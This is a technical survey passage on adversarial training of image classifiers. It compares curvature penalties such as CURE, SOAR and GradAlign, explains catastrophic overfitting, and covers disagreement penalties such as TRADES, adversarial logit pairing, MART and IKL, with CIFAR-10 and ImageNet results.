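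(‖g‖/ν) · [ √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ]

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance is close to 1 if ν is near zero, but only 0.5 if ν = 4. A gradient penalty would be the same in both cases.

In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) prove a similar bound without assuming a quadratic loss. The bound uses the largest curvature anywhere within a given distance of the image. This is impractical to compute during training, so their penalty uses the curvature at the image itself. They estimate it with ten ascent steps for every wrong class, so the computation grows with the number of classes. The method beat a gradient penalty on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at large perturbation budgets, but they did not test it on harder datasets.

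For one CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Practical methods therefore never compute it. They need only its product with a chosen direction z, which two gradients supply:

Hz ≈ [ ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ] / h

### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began with a question about adversarial training. After fine-tuning ordinary networks on adversarial examples, they found that the eigenvalues of H had shrunk sharply. To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained for low curvature directly. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds the penalty

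R = ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂

Penalising curvature equally in all directions would take many gradient computations per image. CURE penalises it only along the direction given by the signs of the gradient's entries, because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

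The distance h also matters. The logits of a ReLU network have zero curvature at almost every point, but their gradients at two points a distance h apart differ if units switch on or off in between.

Computing R takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack. The weight update must also differentiate these gradients, as in double backpropagation. Training starts from an ordinary network and lasts only 20 epochs, with h rising gradually over the first five.

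On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a wider network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this comparable to adversarial training, for which they quote 43.7% and 45.8% from Mądry and colleagues. A gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, leaving the wider network at 44.5%, which is evidence against gradient masking.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) tested the published CURE model with a stronger attack, which ran 200 steps against each wrong class from 20 random starting points. This lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, to 37.57%. The paper's own version of CURE, with a smooth activation function, reached 45.43%, while adversarial training on the same architecture reached 48.79%. Low curvature seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training,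 but not all of it.

### Local linearity regularisation

CURE measures the bend in one direction over a short distance. Qin and colleagues instead search the whole budget for the point where the linear prediction is most wrong:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ |

In the logistic example at ε = 0.1, γ is 0.009. For the earlier loss that is flat up to a distance of 0.01 and then climbs steeply, γ at 8/255 is 2.1. No change δ within the budget can alter the loss by more than |g · δ| + γ, so a developer has to keep both parts small. Each training step has four operations:

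1. Start from a random δ within the budget.
2. Take a few ascent steps that increase the gap between the true loss and its linear prediction.
3. At the resulting δ, compute the gap γ and the slope term |g · δ|.
4. Add λγ + μ|g · δ| to the loss on the unaltered image, and update the weights.

The search resembles PGD and takes similar computation per step, but it needs fewer steps. Two-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 ended with 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, whereas two-step local linearity training reached 44.50%. One step was too few for either method, with local linearity training reaching only 1.6%.

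The best-known result is on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for a budget of 4/255 and attacked it with 200 steps from 20 starting points:

| Training | Ascent steps | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Hours on 128 TPU cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 36 |
| Local linearity | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 7 |

In 2019 they claimed that 47% was the best adversarial accuracy on ImageNet at this budget. They measured it on 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, and it predates AutoAttack. The figure is probably also a little too high, because they left out the attack on every wrong class, which would have taken days on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered their models' accuracy by about two more points. The gradient-penalised Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has since reached 51.58% under AutoAttack at the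 same budget, though with a newer architecture.

Removing the slope term lowered ImageNet accuracy under attack from 47.0% to 41.3%. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the method failed, with accuracy of 6.1% under attack and only 51.2% on clean images, but adversarial training did no better under attack.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best local linearity network reached 52.81% accuracy under the attack that targets every wrong class, three percentage points above adversarial training on the same architecture. However, it used 15 ascent steps, so the method did not reduce computation here as it did on ImageNet.

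### SOAR

CURE leaves the gradient out of its penalty. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, penalise both terms of the quadratic estimate at once. They place H and g in a single matrix M, which has one more row and column than H, and derive the penalty

R = ½ · (dε² + 1) · ‖Mz‖₂

where d is the number of pixel values and z is a random vector. One gradient difference is enough to estimate Mz. They present the formula as an upper bound on what an attacker could gain if the loss were quadratic. For an ℓ∞ attacker it is a loose one, because they first enlarge the permitted region to an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this ball is large enough to change one pixel value by more than its whole range.

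Confident predictions cause a more serious problem, because they shrink the curvature along with the gradient. When the linear classifier scores an image at 5, the penalty nearly vanishes. An attacker with ε = 2 can still push the score to −1, where the loss is 1.313, but the quadratic estimate of that loss is 0.167. Ma and colleagues found that networks trained with the penalty computed at the original image became almost 100% confident, which made the penalty ineffective. They therefore use half the perturbation budget on a single-step attack and compute R at the perturbed image.

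Their table for ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a good illustration of how much depends on the attack. The first-order version penalises only the gradient:

| Attack | PGD-10 training | First-order version | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64% | 65.84% | 87.95% |
| PGD-20 | 42.86% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 41.57% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| Square, without gradients | 47.84% | 35.92% | 35.94% |
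| Targeted APGD on logit differences | 38.99% | 27.56% | 18.25% |

SOAR leads by 13 points under PGD-20 but trails adversarial training by 21 under the targeted attack. It also trails its first-order version under that attack, the strongest one, so the second-order term reduced robustness there. Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may overfit to attacks on cross-entropy, or mask gradients to some extent. They argue against calling it a failed defence, since Square would have brought accuracy to zero if masking were the only protection. That is fair, but a developer would still do better with ordinary adversarial training. They also report that they could not reproduce the results of CURE or local linearity regularisation, which suggests that it is hard to train models well with penalties of this kind.

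### How single-step training collapses

Curvature also explains catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of multi-step robustness during single-step training. Qin and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps used to train a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With one or two steps, γ was on the order of 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four steps, γ was about a hundred times smaller and accuracy was 45.91%. Sixteen steps gave almost no further improvement.

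The collapse develops in stages:

1. Early in training the loss is nearly linear around each image, so one FGSM step finds almost as high a loss as PGD does. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, observed this after 4,000 training iterations.
2. FGSM always moves an image by the full ε. The network can therefore lower its training loss by correcting its predictions at that distance alone, and nothing in training corrects the points in between.
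3. The loss surface bends. Some FGSM examples now have a lower loss than the original image, while a region of high loss forms closer to it.
4. Training on these abnormal examples strengthens the distortion, which produces more of them, as Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes.
5. Often within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero. FGSM accuracy rises and can exceed clean accuracy.

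One network in *SORA*, trained with a fixed budget of 8/255, shows the distortion. Its accuracy under FGSM was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255, although a smaller budget should make an attack weaker. The problem often doesn't show in clean accuracy, so a developer who monitors only clean and FGSM accuracy would think training was going well.

The budget at which the collapse occurs depends on the data and the details of the attack. At 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and 0.42% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. Starting the FGSM step from a random point can prevent the collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but in Lin's experiments at 16/255 training still collapsed in the ninth epoch.

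### GradAlign and ELLE

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way throughout the budget:

R = 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

where η is a random change within the budget. R is zero if the two gradients are parallel. If that held at every point in the budget, the loss would keep rising in the direction that FGSM takes, and the network could not hide a region of high loss along the way. The penalty contains gradients, so training needs double backpropagation.

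ELLE, proposed by Rocamora and colleagues in 2024, avoids this by using only loss values. It picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. For the loss that is flat up to 0.01 and then rises, the values at distances of 0 and 0.02 are 0 and 1, so interpolation gives 0.5 at the midpoint. The actual loss there is 0, so the penalty is 0.25.

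You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, compared both methods with others on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255. ELLE-A is the version of ELLE that adapts the penalty's weight during training, and N-FGSM uses stronger random noise in place of a penalty. The last column adds their own loss to each method:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours | AutoAttack with quadratic bound |
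|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 | 38.48% |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% | 43.52% | 0.97 | 45.51% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 | 47.00% |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 | 47.33% |
| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 | 49.91% |

GradAlign adds 2.4 points to random-start FGSM but takes longer than PGD-10 training, which produces more robust networks. N-FGSM comes within 0.6 points of GradAlign in a fifth of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the methods most prone to collapse, because You and Lee kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images. If a network collapsed late in training, they would still have evaluated a checkpoint from before the collapse.

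### The quadratic upper bound loss

You and Lee use curvature in a different place. Cross-entropy is a simple function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them is never more than ½, whatever the network. This gives a true upper bound on the loss at a perturbed image:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + (p − t) · Δ + ¼ · ‖Δ‖₂²

Here Δ is the change in the logits, p is the vector of probabilities on the clean image, and t is the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the image shows a cat, and an attack changes the logits for cat, dog and bird from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0. The bound is then 0.41 + 0.58 + 0.50 = 1.49, while the true loss is 1.41.

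The developer generates δ with any existing attack and minimises the bound instead of the loss on the perturbed image. This avoids differentiating a gradient, and the extra run on the clean image added 0.1 to 0.3 hours to the methods in the table. The bound penalises the change in the logits directly, so it resembles a disagreement penalty. In the resulting networks, You and Lee measured smaller Hessian eigenvalues.

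Adversarial accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2 points for four of the five methods in the table. Clean accuracy fell in every case, by 0.5 points for N-FGSM and 4.5 for ELLE-A. A variant that shifts gradually from the bound to the ordinary loss during training recovers some clean accuracy but loses part of the gain in adversarial accuracy in most cases.

With random-start FGSM, the bound lowered adversarial accuracy by nearly 5 points and clean accuracy by 13. You and Lee attribute this to poor adversarial examples, since smoothing the network around the wrong points does not help. The same reasoning applies to the TRADES loss, which penalises disagreement between predictions on clean and perturbed images. If a single-step attack on a collapsed network no longer finds harmful changes, a penalty computed on the images it produces has little to correct. *SORA* reports more generally that most single-step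 methods cannot recover once accuracy has collapsed.

### SORA

The method introduced in *SORA* (whose name is easily confused with SOAR) uses curvature to choose the attack's step size and adds no penalty. Single-step training already computes two input gradients, or can do so at almost no extra cost: g at the starting point, which gives the attack its direction, and g′ at the perturbed image, during the weight update. If the loss is linear, the two are equal. The method tracks a running average of

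v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

which is 1 for a linear loss and falls as the loss bends. For the next batch, the largest allowed step is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at twice the budget. At v = 0.5 this is about 10/255, and at v = 0 about 5/255. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and that maximum, so the network can't adapt to one fixed distance.

A related measure, the cosine between g and g′, also gives early warning. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's cosine fell at the same time but takes extra work to compute. ELLE's measure and the divergence used in TRADES reacted later.

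On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its maximum almost throughout, so adjusting it made little difference. The adjustment helped much more on PathMNIST, where SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. The gap was smaller on the ImageNet subset, where SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Removing the adaptive maximum on PathMNIST cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

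### When a curvature penalty is worth its cost

There is little reason to choose GradAlign for small images, because multi-step adversarial training usually produces more robust models and is fast enough to be practical. You and Lee's ten-step run took 2.34 hours on one graphics card.

The case for the penalty is stronger for large inputs, where every attack step takes a lot of computation, but the saving depends on the comparison. Local linearity regularisation was five times faster than adversarial training with 30 steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later obtained 56.12% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 with only three steps of adversarial training, and local linearity regularisation with two steps would save far less time compared with that.

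If compute allows only single-step training, stronger noise is the first remedy to try because it adds the least computation. A curvature penalty is worth adding when noise fails, as it did on PathMNIST. ELLE stayed robust there, but it needed substantially more time or memory than SORA, which now offers an adaptive step size as an alternative.

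## Adding a penalty on disagreement between clean and perturbed predictions

A disagreement penalty compares the network's predictions on a clean image and on a perturbed copy, whereas gradient and curvature penalties use derivatives of the loss. The best-known disagreement penalty is TRADES, published in 2019 and still used as a baseline. Adversarial logit pairing, published in 2018, makes a similar comparison, but within four months a stronger attack had reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to almost zero.

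### Virtual adversarial training

The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p holds the class probabilities for the clean image and q those for the perturbed one,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

Suppose a network with two classes gives a clean image a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and a perturbation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. A stronger perturbation that leaves cat at 0.4 and dog at 0.6 raises it to 0.551. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so the value is the same whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

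Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, made use of this property. They had proposed a first version in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). Their loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images plus

α · average of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

where r is the change of ℓ2 length at most ε that alters the prediction most. The network's current prediction stands in for the label, which is why they call the method virtual. Images without labels can therefore contribute to the penalty. The aim was better accuracy on ordinary test images when few labels are available, and resistance to attackers was secondary.

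The search for r can't begin with a gradient step. KL has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) gives the standard remedy, a second-order approximation:

KL ≈ ½ · rᵀHr

where H now holds the second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r. The worst direction is the one in which H curves most. Miyato and colleagues find it with the power method, which starts from a random direction and multiplies it by H. As with the curvature penalties, the product takes only a gradient computation, and training takes at most three times as long as usual. They fixed α at 1 in all experiments and tuned only ε.

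For small budgets, the penalty therefore grows with ε², whereas the first-order penalty in adversarial training grows with ε. In the linear classifier used earlier, the worst ℓ∞ change at ε = 0.1 lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.731 to 0.668. The KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions is 0.009, compared with 0.081 for the gradient penalty.

### The two parts of robust error

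Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting the robust error, the share of images that a perfect attacker can get misclassified:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the earlier example with 1,000 test images, natural error would be 15% and boundary error 35% if no attack could fool the network on more images.

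A toy problem from the same paper shows that minimising natural error can conflict with minimising robust error. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a switch. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. The example does not prove that image classifiers must have this trade-off, because it lets the attacker move an input to a place where the correct label is different, which the usual budgets for photographs are meant to prevent.

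Neither error has a useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues bound both with surrogate losses. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the prediction, and let φ be a loss such as the hinge loss, with φ(0) at least 1. Any image that counts towards the boundary error has a point x′ on the decision boundary within its budget. There f(x′) = 0, so φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is φ(0), which is at least 1. It follows that

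boundary error ≤ average of max φ( f(x)·f(x′) / λ )

for any positive λ. An older result bounds the natural error, and the sum of the two bounds covers the robust error. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is the tightest possible in the worst case, meaning that for some data distributions nothing smaller would hold.

They tested the bound on two MNIST digits, 1 and 3. It exceeded the measured robust error by about 0.006, and they present this small gap as evidence that the bound is tight. But the robust error was also about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value, even on this very easy task.

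### The TRADES loss and training step

For many classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss, a step they describe as heuristic. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives, the disagreement term is a KL divergence:

L(x) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The weight β corresponds to 1/λ in the bound. One training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

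1. Run the clean images through the network and record their class probabilities.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image.
3. Take ten steps of size 0.007 along the sign of the divergence's gradient, and project back to within 0.031 of the original after each.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean images and add β times the divergence at the perturbed ones.
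5. Take one descent step on the weights, differentiating through both predictions.

This takes about as much computation as adversarial training with a ten-step attack. The loss on a perturbed image shows how the two methods differ. If Δ is the change in the logits, p the clean probabilities, p′ the perturbed ones, and t the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then

L(x′) = L(x) + (p − t)·Δ + KL(p‖p′)

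This holds exactly for cross-entropy. You and Lee's quadratic bound replaces the divergence with ¼‖Δ‖². If the example image shows a cat, the three parts are 0.105, 0.179 and 0.226, which add up to the loss of 0.511 on the perturbed image. Adversarial training minimises the whole sum. TRADES leaves out the middle part and multiplies the last by β.

Dropping the middle part makes the penalty independent of the label, so TRADES also penalises perturbations that move a wrong prediction towards the right answer. If the picture in the example shows a dog, the perturbation reduces the loss from 2.303 to 0.916, but the penalty is still 0.226β.

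### Accuracy at β = 1 and β = 6

Zhang and colleagues trained the wide network WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 0.031, just under 8/255. The first row is the network of Mądry and colleagues:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |

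Raising β from 1 to 6 increased the natural error from 11.4% to 15.1%, but cut the boundary error under the longer attack from 39.7% to 28.5%. At β = 1, both errors were lower for TRADES than for the older network. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the β = 6 network, its accuracy was 53.08%, about 3 points below the figure in the original paper.

The search for the worst perturbation is essential. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an older penalty that compares predictions on a clean image and on a copy with random noise. The network achieved 94.64% accuracy on clean images but 0.15% under PGD-20.

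Choosing a network by its accuracy under a weak attack would have meant choosing the wrong one. Under the C&W attack, the β = 1 network was 84.03% accurate and the β = 6 network 81.24%, so the test measured little more than clean accuracy.

Their sweep on a smaller ResNet-18 traces the trade-off in more detail:

| β | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
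| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

For each point of clean accuracy lost, raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of adversarial accuracy, and raising it from 3 to 5 adds less than half a point. The best β therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters to the developer. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

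The method also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box contest with about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, compare logits instead of probabilities. Their loss is

J + λ · average of D( z(x), z(x′) )

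where J is an adversarial training loss on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, z holds the logits, and D is an ℓ2 loss. They reasoned that adversarial training teaches the network to give x and x′ the same label, but not that x′ is more like x than like any other picture of that class.

Pairing gave modest gains on small images, raising accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on photographs of house numbers. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy under the strongest white-box attack tested was 3.9% with the same adversarial training without pairing and 27.9% with it. The ImageNet attacks were targeted and had a large budget of 16/255. Training took about six days on 53 GPUs.

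Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, using the threat model that Kannan and colleagues had specified. The defended network classified 0.6% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network in the original tests.

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need no perturbed images. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. To their surprise, both appeared to give high robustness on small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the two methods only make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. They concluded that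 adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, especially on top of adversarial training, but much less than originally claimed.

### How matching logits can hide gradients

The pairing term depends on the network's outputs at only two points for each image, x and the x′ that the training attack reached. As in catastrophic overfitting, a network can make the term small by bending the loss surface between those points without moving the decision boundary.

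A short test attack is then likely to miss the remaining adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues used at most ten steps of 2/255, so an attack could move a pixel by at most 20/255, little more than the 16/255 budget. If the first few gradients point the wrong way, the remaining steps can barely make up for it. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found it bumpier after logit pairing.

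The training attack also maximised a different quantity from the one the penalty measures. Wiyatno and colleagues note that including targeted examples changes the inner maximisation. A targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen class, so the x′ it finds need not be the point where the logits move most or the loss is highest. TRADES, by contrast, searches for the x′ that maximises the KL divergence, then trains the model to reduce that same divergence.

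A penalty on the ℓ2 distance between logits can also penalise changes that don't affect any prediction. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 4 and 3, yet the distance between them is 5.2. Clean logit pairing has a more basic fault, because pulling the logits for a cat image towards those for a dog image shrinks the lead of the correct class in both.

TRADES can also hide gradients, since its penalty depends on the x′ that a ten-step attack finds, but the evidence for it is much better than for logit pairing. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy by only 0.18 points. It classified 70.14% of images correctly when the perturbations were computed on a PGD-trained network, so attacks using its own gradients were more effective. AutoAttack lowered the originally reported accuracy by 3 points, whereas logit pairing lost nearly all of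 its accuracy.

Individual TRADES runs can still appear more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes runs whose accuracy is far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, possibly because of gradient masking. Developers therefore can't assume that a new network trained with TRADES will be robust because the published ones were.

### MART

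Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes how much the disagreement term counts for each image. With p_y as the probability of the correct class, *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the loss as

BCE(x′) + γ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

and uses γ = 6. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is close to zero if the network is confidently right about the clean image and close to one if it is confidently wrong. The first term, the boosted cross-entropy, is

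BCE(x′) = −log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′) )

Its second part is a margin term. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) explains that this term widens the distance between the correct class and the most likely wrong class on the perturbed image. MART therefore applies the label to the perturbed image, while TRADES applies it to the clean one.

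The table splits each loss for the example in which the prediction moves from 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog to 0.6 and 0.4, with β = γ = 6:

| Method | Cat: label term | Cat: disagreement term | Dog: label term | Dog: disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.511 | none | 0.916 | none |
| TRADES | 0.105 | 1.358 | 2.303 | 1.358 |
| MART | 1.022 | 0.136 | 1.833 | 1.222 |

MART's disagreement term is a tenth of that in TRADES if the picture shows a cat, as the network predicted, and almost equal to it if the picture shows a dog, which the network misclassified. In MART, it makes sense to penalise changes even in a wrong prediction, because the label term acts on the perturbed image and pulls its prediction towards the right class at the same time.

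MART's reported advantage over TRADES did not hold under a stronger attack. The published MART network, a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, had a reported accuracy of 65.04% under PGD, but Croce and Hein measured 56.29% under AutoAttack. In the same evaluation, a network by Carmon and colleagues with the same architecture, the same number of additional images and a TRADES-type penalty reached 59.53%. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.69% compared with 87.50%. This comparison removes the main evidence that MART's loss is better, but it does not prove that the loss is worse, because the two training runs differed in other ways.

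### The improved KL loss

Cui and colleagues, who proposed the improved KL (IKL) loss in 2023, began by taking the KL divergence apart. Its gradient is the same as that of a sum of two simpler terms:

- A cross-entropy, −Σ_k p_k · log p′_k, in which the clean prediction serves as a soft label. It trains only the perturbed prediction.
- A weighted squared error, ¼ Σ_jk p_j p_k (d_jk − d′_jk)², where d_jk is the difference between the clean logits of classes j and k, and d′_jk the same difference for the perturbed image. It trains only the clean logits.

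The second term is a kind of logit pairing, but it compares differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. The weights p_j p_k concentrate the term on classes to which the network assigns substantial probability. Virtual adversarial training holds the clean prediction fixed, so it uses only the first term.

The IKL loss lets the squared-error term train the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones, and it replaces the term's single-image weights with averages over all images of the same class. These averages are steadier than a single prediction, which may be badly wrong, especially early in training.

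In adversarial training, the resulting method (IKL-AT) made a small difference. RobustBench lists two WRN-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10 that both used 20 million synthetic images. The one trained with TRADES reaches 67.31% under AutoAttack and 92.44% on clean images, and the one trained with IKL reaches 67.73% and 92.16%. IKL therefore gains 0.4 points in adversarial accuracy and loses 0.3 points in clean accuracy, and a slightly larger β in TRADES might have produced the same changes.

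### Smooth adversarial comp-sum losses

A comp-sum loss is built from the leads of the correct class over each of the others. For cross-entropy, the formula is

L = log( 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−(z_y − z_j)) )

The family also includes the mean absolute error, which is proportional to 1 − p_y and so never becomes very large, even for a badly misclassified image. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) introduced smooth adversarial versions, which add a term for how far an attack can shift the correct class's logit relative to the others. This term is also a disagreement penalty, and like the squared error in IKL, it doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits.

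The theoretical case for these losses is stronger than for TRADES in one respect. The TRADES bound compares a classifier with the best possible one of any kind, but a developer can only choose among the functions that a given network can represent. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves bounds that account for this restriction. They limit how much adversarial error can remain once training has brought the surrogate loss close to its minimum for that set of functions. Zhong also shows that some common adversarial losses have no useful bound of this kind.

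Zhong also compares the new losses with a strong TRADES baseline from 2020, averaging each over three runs. He reports significantly higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack in every setting. Changing β can't improve both, so this result is more persuasive than a gain in one, though the losses' own developers made the comparison.

### Recent work on the trade-off

TRADES penalises every change in the prediction, even if the label stays the same. In the example, a fall in the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 1.358 to the loss at β = 6, although the network still predicts "cat". Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that a network should be allowed to respond to such a perturbation as long as the label doesn't change.

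They began with an experiment on images close to the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, then selected the correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make the network misclassify. Cutting the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, barely affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduced level improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images sharply reduced robustness. Earlier methods had disagreed about whether to give images near the boundary more weight or less, and this result supports giving them less.

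Their own method uses the smaller perturbation for boundary images and adds a new consistency term. The method makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. The prediction on a blend of the two attacked versions should match the same blend of the two clean predictions. If the clean predictions for cat are 0.9 and 0.7, the prediction on an equal blend of the attacked images should be 0.8. On three datasets, they report a better balance of clean and adversarial accuracy than four standard baselines and 14 other methods.

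In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of the network on clean images and another on perturbed images, both with cross-entropy and no added penalty, and keep a running average of the two sets of weights. From a certain point in training, they periodically reset both copies to this average. Each copy can have its own learning rate and optimiser, which a single network with a combined loss can't. They report a better trade-off between clean and perturbed accuracy than with methods that change the loss, so a penalty isn't the only way to balance the two.

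Adversarial training can also make a network's uncertainty estimates less useful, which neither clean nor adversarial accuracy measures. In selective classification, a network may decline to answer if it is too uncertain, so its errors should come with high uncertainty. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared a wide range of adversarial training methods under uniform conditions. Several methods raised adversarial accuracy but made networks worse at ranking predictions by uncertainty, so more of the remaining errors would pass as confident answers.

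They propose another disagreement penalty as a remedy. Their network outputs one positive number per class. Each number's share of the sum is the probability of that class, and the sum itself measures the total evidence. The penalty applies the IKL loss to the logarithms of these numbers for the clean and the attacked image. They prove that if no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no class probability can rise by more than about 22% of its value, and the total evidence changes by at most about 11%. In their tests, the penalty improved both robustness and the ranking of errors.

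### Gains from the loss and gains from everything else

Published scores for these methods have risen by almost 15 points since 2019, but only a small part of that comes from the loss. All the networks in the table are for CIFAR-10, and the last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (0.031 in the first row):

| Loss | Network | Additional images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
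| TRADES, 2019 | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| MART, 2020 | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| TRADES-type, 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| TRADES, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| IKL, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.16% | 67.73% |

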